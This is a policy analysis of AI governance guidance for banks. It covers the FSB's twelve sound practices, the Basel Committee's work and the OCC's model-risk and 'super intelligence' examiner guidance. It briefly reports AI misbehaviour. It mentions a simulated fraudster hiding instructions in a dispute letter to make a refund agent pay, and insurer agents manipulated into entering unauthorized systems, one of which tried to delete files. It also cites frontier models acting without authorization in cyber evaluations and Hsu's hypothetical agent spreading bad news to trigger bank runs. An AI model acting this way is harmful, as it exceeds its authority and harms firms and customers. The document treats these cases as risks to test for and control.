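Practices 5 to 10 cover a particular use of AI from the first idea through daily operation. For example, a bank that wants an AI agent to settle disputed card payments should first judge how important and risky this use is, and review that judgment later (5). It should then choose a suitable system, which for small refunds might be a few fixed rules instead of a language model (6). The data for training, testing and running the agent should be accurate, complete, reliable and secure (7).

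If staff cannot explain the agent's decisions, the bank should consider a more explainable system or add other controls (8), such as a cap on the amount the agent can refund. The bank should test the agent before launch and monitor it afterwards (9). It should also decide how closely people need to supervise the agent, with more supervision for agents that do more on their own (10).

The last two practices deal with threats that can come from outside the firm. Practice 11 covers cyber security and other technology risks. The bank could simulate a fraudster hiding instructions in a dispute letter to trick the agent into paying, and share what it learns with others. Practice 12 overlaps with the Basel Committee's third-party principles and covers AI suppliers, including how transparent they are, whom they depend on, and how the bank would keep operating if one failed.

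The FSB called the practices a "menu" and said they were not an international standard, but it "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them. A large bank that uses AI in critical work may need stricter controls, while a small firm can adapt the practices or use only the relevant ones. Firms must still obey local law.

The FSB did not write separate practices for generative and agentic AI. It defined agentic systems as ones that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently, and noted that some practices matter more for them because of this autonomy. It asked the public whether it had struck the right balance between addressing AI in general and addressing these newer forms.

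The 2024 report also helps to show a gap in the practices, because none of the 12 is specifically about market correlation. All twelve funds in the bond example could have followed every practice and still sold the same bonds in the same second. Practice 12 mentions supplier concentration, but the wider problem needs the kind of monitoring that the FSB had found to be at an early stage.

### Replies from industry and its critics

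The public had six weeks to comment. The FSB (2026) received responses from bank and insurance associations in several countries, AI companies, and groups such as the AI Standards Lab. Much of the disagreement was about how supervisors would use the list.

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) wrote to Bowman and Ho on July 21. It welcomed the FSB's leadership but did not want the practices to become prescriptive rules. BPI and IIB, which represent large US banks and international banks operating in the United States, warned that strict expectations for banks could push activity toward competitors with no equivalent rules. The FSB wrote its practices for all types of financial institutions. But examiners visit banks regularly and may never visit a technology company that offers loans, so the same practices could burden banks more.

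The industry had some reason to worry. The law firm Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) says the practices will probably influence supervisors, and advises firms to compare their governance with the practices and keep a central inventory of their AI. An examiner could ask a bank why it had skipped a practice. If enough examiners did so, banks would treat the list as compulsory even though no authority had adopted it as a rule.

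The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a global industry association, was more positive. Its *Response to Consultation* called the account of AI's benefits and risks fair and balanced, and particularly welcomed the point that not adopting AI can be risky. The IIF wanted the final report to say more about defensive uses, such as cyber security and fraud prevention.

Better Markets, which had earlier criticized the Basel Committee's secrecy, made the opposite objection. It found the practices comprehensive and clearly written but thought they could not be enforced and lacked specific expectations. It acknowledged that the FSB's mandate limits what the FSB can demand. The complaint about specificity is stronger, because the FSB could have described adequate testing of an AI agent in detail without making the description binding.

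### The final report

The FSB published the final report on October 15, 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risk after the consultation. The report still contained 12 voluntary practices, so GFMA got the nonbinding text it wanted, though the FSB cannot guarantee how national supervisors will use it.

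By then, the FSB was warning that AI agents could behave unpredictably, take unauthorized actions, or disrupt connected systems. In one case study, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found these problems before they could harm customers, which is a good argument for practice 9. The case also shows why a firm should limit what an agent can access instead of relying only on instructions.

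### The chair's letters on frontier AI

On August 31, 2026, while the FSB was finishing the practices, its chair, Bailey (2026), warned about frontier models in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. In a press release summarizing the letter, the FSB (2026) described the effect of these models on cyber risk as the most immediate concern. Reuters journalist Phoebe Seers reported Bailey's view that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of an attack. An attack that once took skilled criminals months might become cheap enough to try on hundreds of firms.

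The letter followed a series of security incidents. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) linked it to cyber security evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which advanced models had acted without authorization against outside systems. Bailey asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies." The 2017 and 2024 reports had already raised the problem of dependence on shared suppliers, and the letter added the risk of an attack.

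He also asked governments to support the safe release and deployment of AI models as a priority, and said that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. Financial regulators can do little about this, since they generally have no say over which models AI companies release. The FSB said it was considering what it could do within its mandate.

Bailey also saw a danger in the stock market, where investors had borrowed more to buy shares at high prices, partly out of optimism about AI. This could make a future fall in prices worse, and a bank could suffer from such a fall even if it used no AI.

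The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the FSB's June consultation said the sound practices were not meant to solve the frontier problem, though some would help firms respond. The most useful are probably those on cyber security and suppliers, since a bank that has rehearsed its response to an attack and arranged a backup supplier should recover faster. In an FSB (2026) press release in June, Ho described the practices as a way to help firms adopt AI responsibly while the technology changed quickly. That aim is narrower than protecting the financial system from models that firms have not adopted.

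In his next letter, on October 12, Bailey introduced the finished practices to the G20 and again listed AI among the risks to the financial system. Basar reported that the FSB expects safe adoption of AI to remain an important part of its agenda in 2027.

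## How the OCC's AI guidance compares with the international documents

The OCC has its own guidance on many of the risks that the Basel Committee and the FSB describe, and some of it is older than anything either body has published on AI. In 2026 the OCC narrowed its guidance on models and left out generative and agentic AI. It later covered those systems in a separate framework written for its examiners, not for banks.

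### The OCC's positions from 2011 to 2024

In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on model risk, which described how banks should manage the risks of the quantitative models behind their decisions. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. The OCC later applied it to AI. Greenfield (2022), in *Statement of Kevin Greenfield*, told a House task force that many AI tools counted as models under the guidance and that its key principles applied to them.

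In March 2021 the OCC and other US regulators asked the public whether banks needed more clarity about AI. The OCC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists the topics, which include explainability, cyber security, fair lending, oversight of suppliers, and models that update themselves. The agencies received more than 70 comments. By May 2022 the OCC was checking its existing guidance for gaps on the main themes.

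Greenfield, then the OCC's deputy comptroller for operational risk policy, named four key risks: poor explainability, bad data, weak privacy and security, and reliance on suppliers. He warned that if a bank does not properly check a credit model, a bias in its design could go unnoticed until it has harmed customers. He added that hiring an outside company does not reduce the responsibility of a bank's board. The OCC can examine some services that suppliers provide to banks under the Bank Service Company Act. The Basel Committee found in 2024 that many of the OCC's foreign counterparts lack such a power.

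The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued joint guidance on suppliers in 2023. It recommends practices for each stage of a supplier relationship and focuses on riskier relationships, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The Basel Committee took a similar approach in its 2025 principles.

Acting Comptroller Michael Hsu turned to the wider financial system in a June 2024 speech, *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability* (Hsu, 2024). He described three stages of AI adoption, based on the history of electronic trading. AI first gives people information, then helps them act, and finally acts for them. The risks of weak controls rise steeply with each stage, so he wanted banks to wait to enter each new stage until they had proper controls and knew who was accountable.

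Hsu also described a scenario he called "uncomfortably plausible." An AI agent told to maximize stock returns learns that crashes tend to accompany bank runs, bets against several banks, and spreads bad news to start runs on them.

Hsu's most original proposal was to divide responsibility for AI errors between AI companies and their customers, as is already done in cloud computing. He discussed a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible because its chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a refund after his flight. Hsu found the ruling intuitive, but he pointed out that the company running the underlying language model was far better able to fix the problem. American Banker's *Hsu says banks and AI companies should share responsibility for model errors* (2024) reports that he thought the US AI Safety Institute might work out the details. The Basel Committee,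 by contrast, has stressed the bank's own responsibility. Hsu's proposal, made in a speech, did not bind anyone.

### Bulletin 2026-13

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), known as Bulletin 2026-13, replaced the 2011 guidance on April 17, 2026. The OCC issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. It also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models, a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering, and its 2021 examiner booklet on model risk, which had explained how the 2011 guidance related to AI.

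The new guidance defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet that adds up loan balances, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can also be relevant to smaller banks that rely on many complex models.

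Two other changes matter more for AI. The agencies said they will not criticize a bank for not following the guidance, and they excluded generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving." According to a footnote in the guidance, quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, banks' own risk management and governance should guide their controls on anything outside its scope.

The agencies said they revised the guidance because of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling. They wanted each bank to match its effort to its own risks instead of following one approach. The new guidance, like the old, doesn't cover generative AI. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, welcomed the changes and noted that the old guidance predated generative AI, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026).

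### What the OCC has said since

In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. By early December it had not appeared in the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to December 2, or its *2026 News Releases* (2026), which runs to December 4. The OCC had been considering AI guidance for some time. ICBA (2025), a trade group for community banks, reported that in June 2025 Rodney Hood, then acting Comptroller, said the agency wanted to develop guidance and tools to help all banks modernize.

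In its May 2026 risk report, the OCC under Comptroller Jonathan Gould said that AI was "significantly transforming the cyber threat landscape" but also gave banks new defenses, according to RegReport's *New AI products on market present possible risks, benefits* (2026). The Basel Committee reached much the same view of frontier models that month. The OCC also expected that banks might use generative and agentic AI for more important financial decisions. It warned that these systems can be hard to explain and validate, as Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) notes.

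The OCC addressed these systems without waiting for the promised request. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54 of November 4, announced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence." This is the government's new name for AI under a recent executive order, and it does not mean AI that surpasses people. In the framework, the OCC (2026) applies the term even to a simple agent that follows rules. The OCC prepared the document with AI's help, and a person reviewed and approved it.

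The framework has 16 components, including permitted uses, testing, cyber security and internal audit. Examiners may use them to consider what could happen if a system fails and how much it can do without a person. A basic agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework describes both a "human in the loop" and a "human on the loop," who watches the system and can step in but does not approve each action.

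The OCC said its framework for examiners creates no expectations for banks. The agency does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC's tone has changed since 2022, when Greenfield told Congress about the agency's "supervisory expectations for banks' use of AI."

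In September 2026 the US agencies also proposed to replace their 2023 guidance on suppliers, which they considered "overly detailed." Banks would remain liable for what suppliers do in regulated banking work. The agencies later extended the comment deadline to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance stays in place until they finish replacing it.

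### Comparing the three bodies

| Topic | OCC | Basel Committee | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Greenfield called it critical in 2022. The 2026 framework treats it as one factor in how risky a use is. | Observed in 2022 that banks generally seek more insight into a model when the activity is riskier. | Firms that cannot explain a system should consider a more explainable one or add other controls. |
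| Governance | Examiners may look at who is accountable. Banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk. | Boards and senior managers remain responsible for automated decisions. | Boards and senior managers should decide how AI fits the firm's strategy and how much risk to accept. |
| Suppliers | The 2023 guidance applies until the agencies replace it. The OCC can examine some suppliers' services. | The 2025 principles cover the whole relationship, including suppliers' own suppliers. | Practice 12 covers suppliers' transparency, their dependencies and plans for a failure. |
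| System-wide correlation | Model guidance concerns each bank's own models. Hsu warned about AI and financial stability in a speech. | Warned in 2024 that errors in a widely used model could affect many banks. | Named it as a main vulnerability in 2024, but none of the 12 practices is specifically about it. |
| Generative and agentic AI | Outside Bulletin 2026-13. Examiners have had a separate framework since November 2026. | Described the risks of generative AI in 2024 and some controls banks use, but did not require them. | The general practices apply, with closer human supervision of more independent agents. |

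The three bodies mostly agree about the risks but differ more in what they ask of banks. The FSB "strongly encouraged" boards to refer to its practices, while the OCC does not expect banks to use its framework. On paper, the FSB now asks more of an American bank than the bank's own supervisor does. In practice, the OCC matters far more because, unlike the FSB, it can examine and punish the bank.

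### Illustration: two AI systems at one bank

A national bank with $200 billion in assets might use a machine-learning model to estimate how likely credit card applicants are to default. It might also use an AI agent, built on a rented language model, to investigate disputed card payments and issue refunds.

Bulletin 2026-13 covers the credit model because it uses statistics to produce a quantitative estimate and is neither generative nor agentic. The bank is also well above the $30 billion mark. The guidance describes how the bank should develop, validate and monitor the model, but examiners will not criticize the bank just for departing from it. If the bank bought the model, the 2023 guidance on suppliers, which is also nonbinding, would apply too.

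Fair lending law does bind our imaginary bank. Hsu described a case in which another bank's staff found that AI could safely approve many people whom the usual methods had rejected, but they could not easily explain the AI's decisions. That bank's chief executive saw a legal problem, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give specific and accurate reasons when it refuses credit. Our bank would face the same problem however well its model predicts defaults.

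Bulletin 2026-13 does not cover the dispute agent, but the examiner can use the November framework. She might ask which accounts the agent can reach, how large a refund it can issue, whether a person can stop it, and how the bank would handle disputes if the agent failed. The bank doesn't have to organize its controls around these questions. The guidance on suppliers applies to the rented language model, but it isn't binding either.

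If the agent wrongly rejects 2,000 valid claims, the examiner cannot cite the framework as a rule the bank broke, but she can ask whether the bank violated consumer protection law or engaged in an unsafe practice. The bank's size could make enforcement more likely. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the OCC's revised enforcement policy means it may act against a large or complex bank over practices that would not bring the same response at a community bank.

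The FSB's practices cover both systems, and the Basel Committee's principles on suppliers cover the rented language model and any credit model the bank buys. Neither text binds the bank, but US capital rules would if the bank also used the credit model to calculate its required capital.

### Does this leave banks without guidance?

Critics objected that the April guidance left out the systems that banks understand least. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must resolve many AI concerns themselves, especially those about agents. It cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose 978 percent from 2021 to 2025. The increase probably started from very few cases, but it suggests that banks could face legal trouble before regulators tell them what good practice is.

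Others thought banks and examiners could manage without new rules. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks must face these risks even if the technology changes too quickly for definitive guidance. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, pointed out that examiners already had tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

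The November framework resolves much of the objection for national banks, which can read it to learn what examiners may ask. It also weakens the agencies' argument that the technology was too new to cover, since the OCC covered it less than seven months later. The OCC dealt with that newness by writing a document it intends to update regularly. But only the OCC issued the framework, so it does not guide examiners at the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

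A separate complaint, which a better list of questions would not fix, is that examiners have too little power to act on what they find. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks, warning that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

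### Who influenced whom?

The US documents could have influenced the Basel Committee's, because they came first. The US agencies asked for comments on AI in March 2021, a year before the Committee published its newsletter, and both texts cover explainability, cyber risk and suppliers. The joint US guidance on suppliers appeared in 2023, before the Committee released its draft principles in July 2024.

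An earlier date does not prove that one body borrowed from another. The Basel Committee made AI a priority in its 2021–22 work programme, so it took up the subject at about the same time as the US agencies. The FSB had warned about suppliers and uninterpretable models in 2017. Supervisors in many countries were watching banks adopt the same technology and could easily have arrived at similar lists of risks on their own.

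Greenfield's testimony is better evidence because it identifies a person who could carry ideas between the OCC and the Basel Committee. He told Congress in May 2022 that he co-chaired the Committee's Financial Technology Group, where countries share regulatory approaches to AI. He had also helped develop the OCC's own policy on AI risks. A co-chair can probably influence what the group discusses, and can also bring other countries' ideas back to the OCC. Gardineer's later testimony left the OCC's part in the group unclear. Greenfield testified two months after the newsletter came out, but did not say whether he had worked on it or when he had become co-chair.

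The FSB's June 2026 consultation cites three documents that the OCC issued jointly with other US agencies, so the FSB's drafters knew these documents and found them relevant. The citations do not show that the OCC suggested them. The Federal Reserve, whose vice chair for supervision led the committee behind the project, could have done so, or the drafters could have found them on their own, since the documents are public.

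There is less sign of the OCC citing the Basel Committee or the FSB. Greenfield cited no Basel or FSB paper on AI in his testimony, even though he co-chaired the Basel group. The footnotes to Bulletin 2026-13 refer only to US documents. In the opening pages of the November framework, the OCC cites an earlier bulletin, a US statute and an executive order. These citations are weak evidence against foreign influence, because an American agency has good reason to cite American authorities even when it has learned something abroad.

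The framework resembles the FSB's practices, whose final version came out three weeks earlier. Both call for closer human oversight when an AI system acts more independently or could do more harm. The OCC could have taken this idea from the FSB's June draft, but Hsu had already made a similar argument in 2024. On suppliers, the US agencies proposed less detailed guidance only nine months after the Basel Committee finished its principles, so the OCC did not treat those principles as a reason to leave its own guidance unchanged.
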